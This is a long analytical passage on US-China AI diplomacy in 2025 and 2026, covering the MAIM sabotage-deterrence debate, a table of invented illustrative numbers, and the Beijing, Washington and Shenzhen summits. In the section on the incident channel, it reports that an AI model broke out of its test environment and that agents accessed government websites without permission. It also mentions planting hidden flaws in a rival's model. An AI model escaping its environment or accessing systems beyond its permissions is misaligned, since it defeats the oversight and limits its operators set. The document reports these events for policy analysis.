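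Schmidt did not mention MAIM in his written testimony or his opening statement. He did write that "dialogue remains crucial" and that the two countries need channels for shared dangers such as accidental escalation or terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. Neither he nor Wang raised this in their opening statements. Wang, who grew up in Los Alamos, where his parents worked at the laboratory that built the first atomic bomb, asked Congress to help the country achieve "data dominance".

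The hearing is also a rare case in which an official said publicly that one of the five men had influenced him. The committee's chairman, Brett Guthrie, a Republican from Kentucky, said the idea came from a talk Schmidt gave on *Genesis* at the Library of Congress, which had given him "a sense of mission". He summarised the talk as "the U.S. versus China, and who will win the war for AI", the message Congress already found easiest to accept. He did not mention the book's proposal for the two countries to manage AI's dangers together.

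### Schmidt's business interests

Schmidt had a financial interest in several of the things he recommended. He told the committee that he was investing in fusion power, and in his written testimony he asked the government to make fusion a national priority. He also asked for major federal spending on space, a month after becoming chief executive of Relativity Space, a rocket company. He had founded a company, White Stork, to develop military drones, and he and his co-authors wanted the West to make many more drones. He later disclosed that he had invested in Anthropic, one of the companies in the AI race.

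His think tank also brings buyers and sellers together. Goldman describes its June 2025 AI exhibition in Washington, where technology executives met defence officials while drones flew overhead. The Wire China had reported in 2022 that many people praised Schmidt's work on competition with China, while others thought he had too much influence. Wang's company, which sold services to the government and the leading laboratories, was valued at nearly $14 billion, according to the House record.

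These interests are a good reason for caution about the competitiveness part and the testimony, where Schmidt asked for public money in fields he had invested in. They might also have made him and Wang less keen on a Manhattan Project, since a single government project could push private laboratories aside. They do much less to explain MAIM, because an investor in AI companies gains little from a theory that makes the companies' data centres targets and delays their most valuable product.

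## Whether threatened sabotage could keep the peace

MAIM soon drew detailed criticism from people who share Schmidt's worry about superintelligence. RAND, a research institute that helped develop American nuclear strategy, published *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) the same month. In April, Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* compared MAIM with MAD point by point. *Refining MAIM* (2025) gives the personal view of David Abecassis, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) appeared in AI Frontiers, a magazine that Hendrycks edits. Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja answered all these critics there in September.

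### What MAD asked of each side

Mazarr returned to the subject in early 2026 with *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, which argues that MAIM reverses the logic of MAD. MAD made a first strike pointless, whereas MAIM relies on one to keep order.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a nuclear first strike as worthwhile only if the attacker values victory at more than V = (I + (1 − π)D) / π, where I is the cost of the attempt, π the chance of destroying the enemy's arsenal, and D the damage from retaliation. If π is 10 per cent, D is 1,000 and I is negligible, V is 9,000. As π falls towards zero, V grows without limit, so no prize is worth the attack. The paper finds no such protection in a race for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, because the loser would have no credible threat of retaliation.

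Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM should not be judged by comparison with MAD. They say that MAIM needs no retaliation, and that the threat works even if nobody can prove who carried out the sabotage. They compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme.

The Iranian case helps advocates of deterrence by sabotage less than they suppose. The United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants in June 2025 because years of threats, sanctions and covert sabotage had not persuaded Iran to stop enriching. The bombing shows that a strong state can attack a weaker one's project, but China and the United States can each destroy the other's cities.

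Another difference is that a country gives up nothing by not launching a missile, whereas under MAIM it must give up something it wants. Rehman and colleagues argue that halting an AI programme would have "essentially the same costs" as losing it to sabotage, so a government might as well risk continuing. This is too strong, because MAIM would forbid only a bid for dominance. A country that held back could keep training and selling ordinary AI, which an attack on its data centres might interrupt. How much it would give up depends on what its rivals counted as a bid for dominance.

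### Seeing the project in time

Arnold thinks intelligence services would watch chips, computing power and data centres, which are visible, and overlook progress that comes from better algorithms, new model designs and ways of learning from less data. His example is DeepSeek's R1 model of January 2025, which cost much less to develop than leading American models and surprised senior officials of both the Biden and Trump administrations.

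R1 is only partial evidence for this. It brought a Chinese company close to the American leaders, whereas a country seeking dominance would have to leave everyone else far behind. Better algorithms also achieve more when run on more chips, so a government trying to pull ahead would still want the largest data centres it could get. But every gain in efficiency makes a rival's chip count a less reliable measure of its capabilities.

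American analysts might see China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud-computing service and mistake this for an attempt to build superintelligence quickly. They might also miss a new model design. Arnold expects governments to make such mistakes more likely by publishing false accounts of slow progress, because a state that seems to be behind is less likely to be sabotaged.

China would also be able to see more of American AI development than the United States could see of China's. According to AI Frontiers, security at American laboratories remains lax, while Chinese companies work closely with a state that surveils its own citizens. Americans can study the models that China releases openly, but these reveal much less about what a laboratory is currently training. The United States would then be more exposed to the threat of sabotage. An obvious American response would be to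 tighten security, which Schmidt and his co-authors fear would make sabotage more likely.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that frontier projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware in buildings that give off a great deal of heat. This is a good answer for the present, but *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, from the Modern War Institute at the US Military Academy at West Point, questions the assumption that great powers will recognise the critical threshold before superintelligence arrives. Finding a hot building by satellite does not settle whether they will.

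Sabotage depends on time as well as visibility. Abecassis gives weight to the view that an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems improve AI without people, might take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections run from months to years. Neither estimate comes from experience, since nobody has carried out a full recursion. A government would also need part of that time to satisfy itself that its spies were right.

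### Where to draw the line

Even if Chinese intelligence could see everything inside an American laboratory, Beijing would still have to decide when the Americans had gone too far. A nuclear attack is a single unmistakable event, but Wildeford and Delaney expect AI to advance in steps, each too small to justify an attack.

This is hard to fix, according to MIRI's Abecassis, because a model trained to program well will probably also be better at AI research, so the dangerous ability can arrive as a by-product of a commercial one. Developers cannot reliably predict what the next model will do, and they often extend its abilities after training by giving it new tools. Hendrycks proposes drawing the line at thousands of AI systems doing fully automated research, but Abecassis objects that a rival that waited for that would be reacting at the last possible moment.

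Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a threat does not need a precise red line to deter. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on vital infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no rival has tested the threat. IAPS gives the similar example of Russia, which is restrained by not knowing exactly what one of its aircraft would have to do before a NATO country shot it down.

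Vague threats, though, work much better against acts that everyone already considers hostile. The hacker or pilot in these examples knows that he is intruding on another country. An engineer in California who hands a little more of his research to a machine is working on his own company's computers, much as he did last month, and has no reason to think of a foreign government.

Abecassis also argues that using threats to obtain inspections is circular, because a state cannot credibly threaten to punish a violation that it needs inspectors to detect. It would have to threaten ordinary data centres or other assets instead, and governments have reason to resist such blackmail. Spying can partly solve this problem by giving the first warning of a violation, but this would be easier for Beijing than for Washington.

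Abecassis would move the line much earlier, to the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. Outsiders can see these more easily and would have time to respond. But countries would give up some of the benefits of advanced AI as well as avoiding the dangers, and neither government has shown any wish to do that.

### Repairs and copies

Even a well-timed attack may only slow the target down. Engineers follow a model's performance closely during its main training, so they would probably notice interference and return to an earlier saved copy. Abecassis estimates that even Stuxnet damaged only about 11 per cent of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached, well below the fifth often quoted. Data centres have different equipment and different operators, and staff could turn off the power before a worm had spread through all of them.

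Abecassis also draws on two war games, Superintelligence Rising and AI 2027. In these, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's AI projects in secret, and both continued development, but more slowly. He admits the sample is small, but he had not yet seen a case in which spying, cyberattacks or even bombing stopped AI development.

The best reply is that a saboteur need not destroy much. IAPS suggests that China could plant a hidden flaw in an American model, or merely claim to have done so, and American commanders might be afraid to use the model for military purposes. A false claim would take Beijing almost no effort, and it would not even need to find the project. But such claims would lose their effect over time, since any government could make them about any model, and engineers would have time to check.

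Hendrycks and Khoja add that a powerful state could block the supply of advanced chips for months or years. They argue that MAIM would still be useful if a determined rival went ahead, because the rival would have to spend heavily on protection and might choose less risky research methods. That is a reasonable defence of sabotage as a way to slow a rival, but they are no longer claiming that the threat prevents the race.

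### A war over data centres

Rehman and colleagues doubt that either country would carry out the threat. Mazarr, restating their argument, says that neither could hit hundreds of AI-related targets on the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney think even a cyberattack might be dangerous enough to deter the attacker. The 2018 American nuclear policy review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, and Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war, so Washington could deter them from sabotage.

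Fear of acting too late might instead lead countries to attack. Mazarr notes that a country that reached superintelligence before its rival struck could prevent the strike, so the rival would have to act early, on poor information. Arnold describes the resulting spiral, in which each side suspects the other is about to attack and considers attacking first. Rehman and colleagues feared "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

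Schmidt and his co-authors would reduce this danger with a ladder of agreed responses. IAPS lists steps it might include, from cyberattacks through severed cables and the assassination of researchers to missile strikes and, at the top, a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere to wreck electronics across the continental United States. China is less likely to take the more severe steps, so its most credible threats are the ones that would do the least harm.

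Hendrycks and Khoja argue that critics blame MAIM for dangers that come from the race itself, which would tempt rivals to sabotage each other even without MAIM. This is their strongest argument, and it is largely right about the temptation. But they also want international opinion to become more accepting of efforts to disrupt a rival's superintelligence project. If it did, a government that would once have held back might attack, and the theory would be partly responsible.

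Such an attack may be most likely once a war has already begun. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war, and IAPS observes that an attack on data centres in America would seem less outlandish once the United States and China were fighting there. If the threat becomes fully believable only after fighting starts, it will have done little to keep the peace.

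Oscar Delaney, who wrote the IAPS review in December 2025, estimated about a 25 per cent chance that MAIM slows AI by six months or more. He reached this by multiplying a 70 per cent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, a 60 per cent chance that it would then seriously sabotage American AI, and a 60 per cent chance that Washington would back down. He treated the three as largely independent, although China's willingness to attack clearly depends on how it expects Washington to respond. The figure is a considered guess, and a fairly generous one given that he had co-written an article saying that mutual sabotage probably wouldn't work.

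### What the objections do to the numbers

The table starts from the case in the worked example where the threat held. Success was worth 100, the loss from failure (L) was 50, and the project's chance of success (s) was 26 per cent. Each row changes one assumption, which separates objections about s from objections about L. The numbers are invented.

| Changed assumption | s | Threat works if s is below | Result |
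|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 33% | Holds back |
| Rival has only a 40% chance of noticing | 51% | 33% | Races |
| Rival notices, but dares to act only half the time | 53% | 33% | Races |
| Rival always notices, but its attacks stop the project only half the time | 40% | 33% | Races |
| Saved copies cut the loss from failure to 20 | 26% | 17% | Races |
| Staying out of the race costs 45 | 26% | 3% | Races |
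| Failure brings wider attacks and costs 200 | 26% | 67% | Holds back |

Poor observation, unclear lines and fear of war all raise s. Easy repair raises s and also lowers L. The fourth row matters most for policy because if engineers can usually repair the damage, even perfect spying does not make the threat effective.

Heavier punishment, in the last row, does make deterrence work, but only if the leader believes it will come. If he thinks it is a bluff, s returns to about 80 per cent and L to 50. Abecassis makes the same point without the arithmetic. Denying success is a fairly stable form of deterrence, but sabotage probably cannot deny it reliably, so MAIM would drift towards threatening wider, more dangerous attacks.

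### Threats and negotiated limits

A treaty that capped the size of training runs would face many of the same problems as a threat of sabotage. Its parties would need to detect a forbidden project, agree on what was forbidden, and talk to each other quickly when something looked wrong. The two approaches differ in what a country can do once it suspects a violation. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, at a site where the ABM Treaty did not allow one. Moscow denied the violation for six years, then admitted it and took the radar down. If Washington had relied on sabotage instead, it would have had to either attack the site or let the matter go.

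The United States could argue for six years over one radar because that radar could not decide a war. A government that believed its rival was months from superintelligence could not wait so long, and a treaty without force behind it would do little to reassure that government. Yudkowsky drew that conclusion in 2023, when he wrote in *Time* that the parties to a moratorium on frontier AI should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. He wanted an agreement first, with force to uphold it, whereas Schmidt and his co-authors hope that fear of force will lead to an agreement later.

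One argument that deterrence makes negotiated limits unnecessary is that each government can spy and carry out sabotage on its own. Hendrycks and Khoja say that minimal forms of MAIM require no new treaties. They also argue that wary rivals would not accept a voluntary halt unless someone could detect and stop cheating, so the means of sabotage must exist before any agreement is worth signing.

Critics argue that MAIM cannot last without negotiated limits. IAPS thinks verification is crucial to whether a standoff would hold for years, since without it each government would feel pressure to cheat before the other did. Hendrycks and Khoja concede much of this. They write that the more stable forms of MAIM include verification and enforcement, and they call its tools "scaffolding" for agreements. They disagree with the critics mainly about whether deterrence or negotiated limits should come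 first.

The opposing view is stronger on stability. A government cannot make its red line understood without telling the other where it is, and without some access, it cannot be confident that the other has not crossed it. The threat of sabotage can give governments a reason to negotiate communication and access, but it cannot replace them. A purely unilateral version of MAIM would leave two frightened governments guessing, as Rehman and colleagues describe.

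Some researchers think governments could reach limits without threats. The Washington Examiner's *Mutually assured malfunction and the new AI cold war* links Schmidt's proposal to "The Manhattan Trap", a paper in which Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that a superintelligence race would endanger the racers through war and loss of control. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) describes their model as a trust dilemma, or assurance game, and examines when self-interest would lead states to a moratorium. If the model is right, proof of restraint matters more than punishment. But the model depends on both governments fearing the race, and the Chinese delegates at Geneva treated runaway AI as an academic question.

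RAND's researchers have since moved towards resilience. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, while Washington watches China closely, keeps up in AI, and hides, spreads out and defends its own data centres. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also want a sturdier AI industry to deter conflict without holding back American technology. The idea resembles what submarines did for nuclear forces, because a country that expects to survive an attack has less reason to panic.

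Mazarr's plan is nearly the opposite of what Schmidt and his co-authors recommend, since they want both countries to leave their largest data centres exposed. It suits a world in which superintelligence arrives gradually and unevenly, as he expects, with no single moment at which one side can dominate. If he is wrong, hidden and fortified American sites would give Beijing strong reason to fear that the United States was about to dominate. Under his plan, Washington would also try to see as much as possible of China's programme while concealing its own, and if China did the same, they could not both succeed.

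### Faster progress and China's position in 2026

Delaney suggests in a review that MAIM depends on AI improving at a moderate pace. If AI improves too fast, China may not notice in time, and if it improves slowly, China can keep up and has no reason for sabotage. A takeoff lasting months to years gives China a motive and an opportunity.

Faster progress also hurts negotiated limits, because limits on AI would have to be in place before the dangerous stage began, and the single sentence on nuclear weapons at Lima took more than a year to agree. A government can issue a threat quickly, but safeguards such as inspections, agreed signals and remote data centres would take about as long to arrange as a treaty. If AI advanced faster than that, the threat would be in place without the safeguards.

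Chinese leaders do not seem to have been preparing for such a moment. In early 2026 Mazarr wrote that, according to most reports, Chinese experts saw no decisive disadvantage approaching. They regarded the competition as gradual and thought that spreading and using AI mattered as much as having the best model. IAPS adds that influential people in China are more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. A government with these views has little reason to sabotage American laboratories, so the absence of serious sabotage cannot be credited to MAIM. It also has little reason to accept a cap, especially one that would fix the American lead in chips.

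If Beijing changed its mind, it would have options short of an attack. It could try to steal the American model. In a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's article, one defender of MAIM counts such theft as a mild form of sabotage because it narrows the gap. But China has fewer advanced chips on which to run a stolen model. Beijing could instead demand that both countries slow down, and threaten sabotage if Washington refused. Wildeford and Delaney expect that an American president who negotiated under that threat would face accusations of giving in to blackmail. Hendrycks and Khoja regard the threat as a path to agreement, but it could make an agreement harder to defend in Washington.

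## The return to official talks, 2025–2026

After the Lima meeting, Jake Sullivan advised Trump's incoming team to keep up the AI dialogue with Beijing. He told the Los Angeles Times that the new officials had a "far more laissez-faire" view and "didn't seem particularly interested in it". They did not take up the dialogue for more than a year. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the two governments kept bargaining over AI during that time, but mainly over chip exports and computing power.

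Aalok Mehta, who directs an AI centre at CSIS, told the Los Angeles Times in May 2026 that almost no American policymakers supported formal talks with China on governing AI, because they saw AI as a winner-take-all race. Policymakers who believe this have little reason to negotiate, since any limit would delay their victory. Schmidt had made much the same argument to Congress in April 2025, when he said that America had to reach superintelligence first.

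### The alarm over Mythos

In the spring of 2026 the American company Anthropic revealed Claude Mythos, a model it kept from general release. The Los Angeles Times reported that people in industry and government regarded Mythos as an unprecedented cyberweapon because it could break into government databases, banks and health systems. Officials told the newspaper that alarm in Washington and Beijing had led to quiet discussions about an emergency channel for AI. Sullivan said the administration's attitude had changed "in the past few weeks".

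Mythos probably succeeded where years of warnings had failed because people could fear it without believing in superintelligence. At Geneva the Americans had asked the Chinese to worry about runaway AI, which the Chinese delegates considered academic. A program that can break into a bank's computers is a familiar danger, and a criminal could use it as easily in Shanghai as in New York. Kissinger and Allison had wanted each president to tell the other how he judged the risks of AI, and by May 2026 the two presidents could at least discuss the same example.

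Mythos also showed how far ahead the Americans were. Daniel Remler, the former State Department official who had been at Geneva, said that many Chinese technologists were impressed by the model "to the point of despair". He added that some leaders of China's best laboratories had said they might never catch up. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang had predicted that a state facing a large disadvantage would turn to sabotage. Beijing publicly responded by agreeing to talks. This is only weak evidence against their theory, because good sabotage stays secret and Mythos was well short of superintelligence.

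In April the White House's science office accused Chinese actors of "industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models, which means training cheaper models on their answers. The office said that these copies lose the original models' safeguards, though it did not accuse the Chinese government of approving the practice. American officials therefore expected weaker copies of other American models to spread through China even if Anthropic guarded Mythos perfectly.

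### Beijing, May 2026

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. On 19 May Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, announced that the two presidents had held constructive discussions on AI and agreed to start a government dialogue on it. The White House had not yet formally announced the agreement. In *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter from the Beijing organisation Concordia AI, *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* described the agreement as promising to end a two-year freeze in formal talks on AI risks, last held in Geneva.

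Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, called the planned talks one of the three most important achievements of the visit. He told CNBC that "the two A.I. superpowers are going to start talking" and would set up a protocol to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. In Cold War terms this is nonproliferation rather than arms control, because neither government would have to limit what it builds for itself. It is also where the two governments can most easily find a common interest, as Allison had argued from the example of nuclear weapons.

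Trump was less committed. Asked on Fox News whether he and Xi might agree on guardrails, he said they had talked about it and that it "could be". But he said it was "a little hard" to put on guardrails while the two countries were competing, and he spent much of his answer on how far ahead the United States was. The 1963 test ban is a fair reply to him, since Washington and Moscow agreed on it in the middle of an arms race. His point is still reasonable for limits on the technology itself, which would hold back the leader more than the follower, but it does not apply to keeping models from terrorists, since neither country gains if terrorists get them.

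The announcement did not specify what the dialogue would cover or who would attend. Before the summit, Xie Feng, the Chinese ambassador in Washington, had suggested a wide agenda, with a "race to the top" on safety. Bessent's aim was narrower. He expected talks to begin within four to eight weeks, between mid-June and mid-July, but Beijing did not confirm the date.

### What Chinese experts were saying

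In January 2024 two Tsinghua researchers had dismissed the idea that a super-AI would exterminate humanity as partly science fiction. Two years later scholars there took loss of control more seriously. Sun Chenghao, of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, listed loss of control over AI agents among the cross-border risks the United States and China should assess together, along with terrorist misuse and deepfakes. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a think tank that foreign scholars link to the Ministry of State Security, warned that loss of control over AI could cause trouble in nuclear, biological and financial systems. CICIR cited Mythos as an example of how quickly the technology was moving.

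Other Chinese figures had called for talks before Mythos appeared. At Davos in January, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences asked for a revival of the official dialogue, and at the Munich Security Conference in February, the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying urged cooperation on catastrophic risks. So Mythos does not explain all of the change. But none of these people speaks for the government, and several published in the week of Trump's visit, when Beijing wanted a friendly atmosphere. Their articles are better evidence of what Chinese experts are now allowed to say in public than of what Xi believes.

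They also proposed ways to cooperate. Xiao Qian, the deputy director of Sun's centre, thought a sweeping agreement was unrealistic. She proposed technical exchanges on how to test models, joint exercises and a way to report AI incidents, and she warned that one country might mistake a malfunction in another's AI for a deliberate attack. Sun wanted to build on the Lima statement. He argued that other nuclear powers could adopt it, and that China and the United States could agree on red lines for AI in the systems that support nuclear decisions, since a total ban there was unrealistic. These red lines would begin to fill the gap the Lima statement left on warning systems.

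Cai Cuihong of Fudan University gave the clearest statement of Chinese suspicion. She favoured exchanging information on incidents, testing methods and deepfake detection, provided that the exchange was mutual. But she said China would not accept "being folded passively" into rules for assessing risk that the United States had written alone. She also feared that Washington would use safety as a reason to restrict open-source models, cloud services and the movement of scientists. Her worry has some basis, because American officials already cite security to justify limiting Chinese access to chips and cloud computing, and they could use a joint list of dangerous AI abilities to decide what else to deny China.

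Americans are suspicious of China in turn. The Los Angeles Times describes a pattern in which Beijing says it is behind, gets easier terms and leaves Washington feeling cheated, as many Americans came to feel about China's entry into the World Trade Organization. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment reports that people in the American AI community also wonder whether China's stated preference for practical applications over artificial general intelligence is "a fake out" for a programme hidden in the mountains. Most insiders the newspaper consulted think Beijing's guidance to companies shows its real intentions. Company valuations support their view. Sheehan put OpenAI's value at nearly $800 billion and that of leading listed Chinese companies at about $20 billion.

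Scott Kennedy of CSIS says the Chinese see several AI races and care most about spreading AI through factories and the rest of the economy. If he is right, Chinese officials have reason to ask why they should give up anything to stop a danger that American companies are creating. That would make it hard to persuade Beijing to accept a cap on the most powerful models, even though the Americans would have to give up more. An arrangement for reporting accidents would avoid the question of who is to blame.

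### Washington, September 2026

The two governments next discussed AI as part of their trade negotiations. Teams led by Bessent and the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, met in New York on the weekend before Xi's state visit. Berkowitz reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that Bessent concentrated on setting up an incident channel, an agreed line the governments can use to warn or question each other about an AI emergency. Xinhua describes the New York exchanges as candid, in-depth and constructive in a report that China Daily published as *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

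The setting differed from Geneva, where the National Security Council and the State Department had faced the Chinese foreign ministry. Bessent and He could trade concessions on tariffs and farm goods in the same talks, which gave Beijing a reason to keep them cordial. The two men were also in regular contact, so the dialogue could not lapse as easily as it had in 2024. But neither man commands soldiers or runs a laboratory, and a finance minister may not be the right person to explain a failed weapons test.

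On 22 September, two days before the state dinner, Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme to control" AI. He compared worries about its safety to climate change, which he calls a hoax. He also announced that his government would call the technology "super intelligence". The term normally means a machine far more capable than the best humans, but Trump uses it for all AI.

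The White House published its account of the summit late on 25 September. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange by November, and a communication channel for "SI incidents". The Chinese account, in Global Times' *China, US reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026), lists the same two items in nearly the same words, but calls the technology AI. The governments had therefore agreed on the substance, though there was little of it. Guo had already announced the dialogue in May.

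Trump wrote that Xi "seemed to like" the new name, "super intelligence". Beijing neither confirmed nor denied this, according to The Straits Times' *China says it ‘respects’ Trump’s ‘super intelligence’ switch from AI*. Its foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording. In Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026), the spokesperson added that the parties could seek consensus as the technology developed, but did not endorse the new name.

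The more important difference was over regulation. After meeting Xi, Trump said that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same. Wang Yi, however, says in The New Indian Express' *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026) that the presidents agreed to make good use of their AI dialogue and to work together to prevent the misuse and abuse of AI. China has regulated generative AI since 2023, so Beijing hardly wants to leave AI alone. Trump may have meant that Xi had not asked him for new limits, which fits both accounts.

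### Whether the channel is worth having

Jeffrey Prescott, who served in the Biden administration and now works at the Carnegie Endowment, thought the summit had achieved almost nothing. In *Trump Had the Chance to Address U.S.-China AI Safety*, Prescott (2026) points out that in the same week, OpenAI announced a pause in training its most capable models after one broke out of its test environment. He complains that the heads of AI companies were at the White House for dinner, not to negotiate. If a worse incident comes before governments act, he expects people to remember the summit as "a fatal blunder".

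He is also scornful of the incident channel. Citing Politico, he says it may amount to Bessent and the vice premier picking up their phones, which he compares to keeping direct messages open on social media. He cites WIRED's report that Trump had not approved anything more formal and that China had been noncommittal. The second point was partly out of date by the time Prescott published it on 30 September, because both governments had put the channel in writing. But as Berkowitz observed, neither had said what would count as an incident or what one side would tell the other.

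CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) also reports that there were no major breakthroughs, but says analysts saw value in the new working groups, which could stop disputes from escalating. The case for the channel is stronger than this suggests. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese ministry's network during a test that went wrong, Chinese investigators would trace the intrusion to American servers and would probably blame the National Security Agency. Xiao had warned of this kind of mistake in May, and part of the scenario had happened by September. OpenAI's agents had reached the websites of the US Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission without permission, and Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* adds an Australian government portal to the list.

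The Washington–Moscow hotline, set up in 1963, had a similar use during the Six-Day War in June 1967. After Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, the US Navy sent aircraft towards the scene. President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet leaders that the planes were going to help the ship and not to join the war. Soviet commanders could see the aircraft, and the warning gave them a harmless explanation.

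But Johnson's message was easy to believe, because the planes did what he said they would. An American official who blamed an escaped AI for a break-in would be asking for more trust. When the retired officers and scholars rehearsed an accident between two imaginary countries in their Track II dialogue, nobody believed the side that blamed its algorithm. For the channel to work, the governments would need to agree beforehand on what evidence to hand over, such as records of the test and of the agents' instructions. A company might object to giving those to a foreign government, and an intelligence agency certainly would.

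A crisis line also works only if someone answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers and Beijing refused. China has tended to treat contact between the armed forces as a favour it can withdraw when it is angry, so a line may fail in the crisis it was built for. Bessent and He have talked through several trade disputes, which makes their link more dependable, but it lasts only as long as they keep their posts. The September summit dealt separately with part of the military problem. According to the Chinese account, the two armed forces agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible".

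In 2022 Schmidt had asked whom Americans and Chinese should call about an alarming event in AI. By late September 2026 they had someone to call, at least for the time being, which was a gain over Geneva. But Schmidt had also wanted notice before a surprise, like the notice given before a missile test. Nothing the governments published commits either to warn the other about a new model. Washington would have found that hard to promise, since the companies decide when to reveal what they have built.

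### Shenzhen, November 2026

China was to host the leaders of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November, and both governments had promised the next round of the dialogue by then. In New York on 10 November, Bessent said he wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to the Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the governments to compare ways of testing advanced models and of keeping human judgment in command, which is close to the technical exchanges Xiao had proposed in May. Bessent did not say whether the incident channel was working yet, according to VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026).

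Washington tightened its control of the technology in the days before the summit. On 15 November the United States and nine partners, including Japan, India and Britain, signed a declaration in San Francisco on protecting sensitive technology and supply chains. On 16 November the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in foreign data centres that Chinese companies rent. Export controls had dominated the Geneva talks in 2024, but this time Beijing went ahead with the meeting. Bessent says that Chinese companies were ordering few of the American chips they could still buy because they wanted to build their own. A more important reason may be that the dialogue required little of China, so Beijing had no concession to withhold.

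Trump and Xi met on 19 November. According to the Chinese account from Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and "ensure that AI remains under human control". On the same day Trump told the APEC leaders that AI was "almost completely good", with some bad elements that needed care. He said he would not allow "globalist regulation" of it, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*.

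The main result came out a day later, when Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. In the same interview, he rephrased this as "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

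These are very different promises. If people must take part in any military decision that AI makes, neither country may use a drone that picks its own targets, or perhaps a missile defence that fires faster than a person can react. Schmidt's commission had opposed such a ban in 2021, and both armed forces are developing weapons that the ban would forbid. The version about major operations is easy to keep, because a general ordering an invasion counts as human involvement, whatever the machines do afterwards. It would rule out an AI starting a war by itself, which neither government wanted.

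The understanding is broader than the Lima statement on nuclear weapons but much less solid. The White House and the Chinese foreign ministry both published the Lima sentence, after more than a year of negotiation. Only the American side has described the agreement on military AI, in Bessent's interview. The remark by Xi that Xinhua published was about human control in general, so China has made no public commitment on military AI that it could break. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that more than a week after the summit neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

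Trump went further than Bessent at a press conference on 20 November, saying that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails, the two of us", because super intelligence might be "too super". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), an NPR report, calls this a new move for a president who had insisted that regulation would help China. Trump did not say what the guardrails would be or when the governments would negotiate them. He also said he would sell China only older chips.

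In May Trump had thought it hard to combine guardrails with competition. His new position is consistent with his speech to APEC, where he rejected worldwide rules but not a deal between two leaders. Kissinger and Allison made a similar choice in 2023, when they put the two presidents first and left a wider agreement until later. Beijing has said that the United Nations should be the main channel, and Cai argues that AI governance must not become a closed club. But China has twice agreed to a bilateral dialogue with Trump, so these views may not be a serious obstacle.

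Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) quotes Cui Fan, an economist in Beijing, who thought Washington was looking for a way to manage risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage. He was probably right, and Trump did not hide this aim, saying at the press conference, "Whoever wins SI wins." The Chinese response in Shenzhen suggests that Beijing will accept talks on those terms, at least while it loses nothing by doing so.

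The presidents also met Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen, where the three declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and agreed to talk about reducing nuclear risks. The meeting was a chance to add Russia, which had been the main opponent of such wording, to the Lima principle, as Sun had suggested for other nuclear powers. The parts of the declaration that Xinhua reported do not mention AI. Global Times later called three-way arms negotiations neither fair nor realistic while China's arsenal was so much smaller than the American and Russian ones. Beijing held the same position when Kissinger was trying to interest it in arms control for AI.

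After Trump and Xi met, Veja reported that the two governments still had to settle the details of the incident channel and were expected to do so within days. Trump and Xi expected to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami. Yun Sun, director of the China programme at the Stimson Center, told VOA before the Shenzhen meeting that the midterm elections would make Congress less predictable for Beijing but would not change its approach to the United States.

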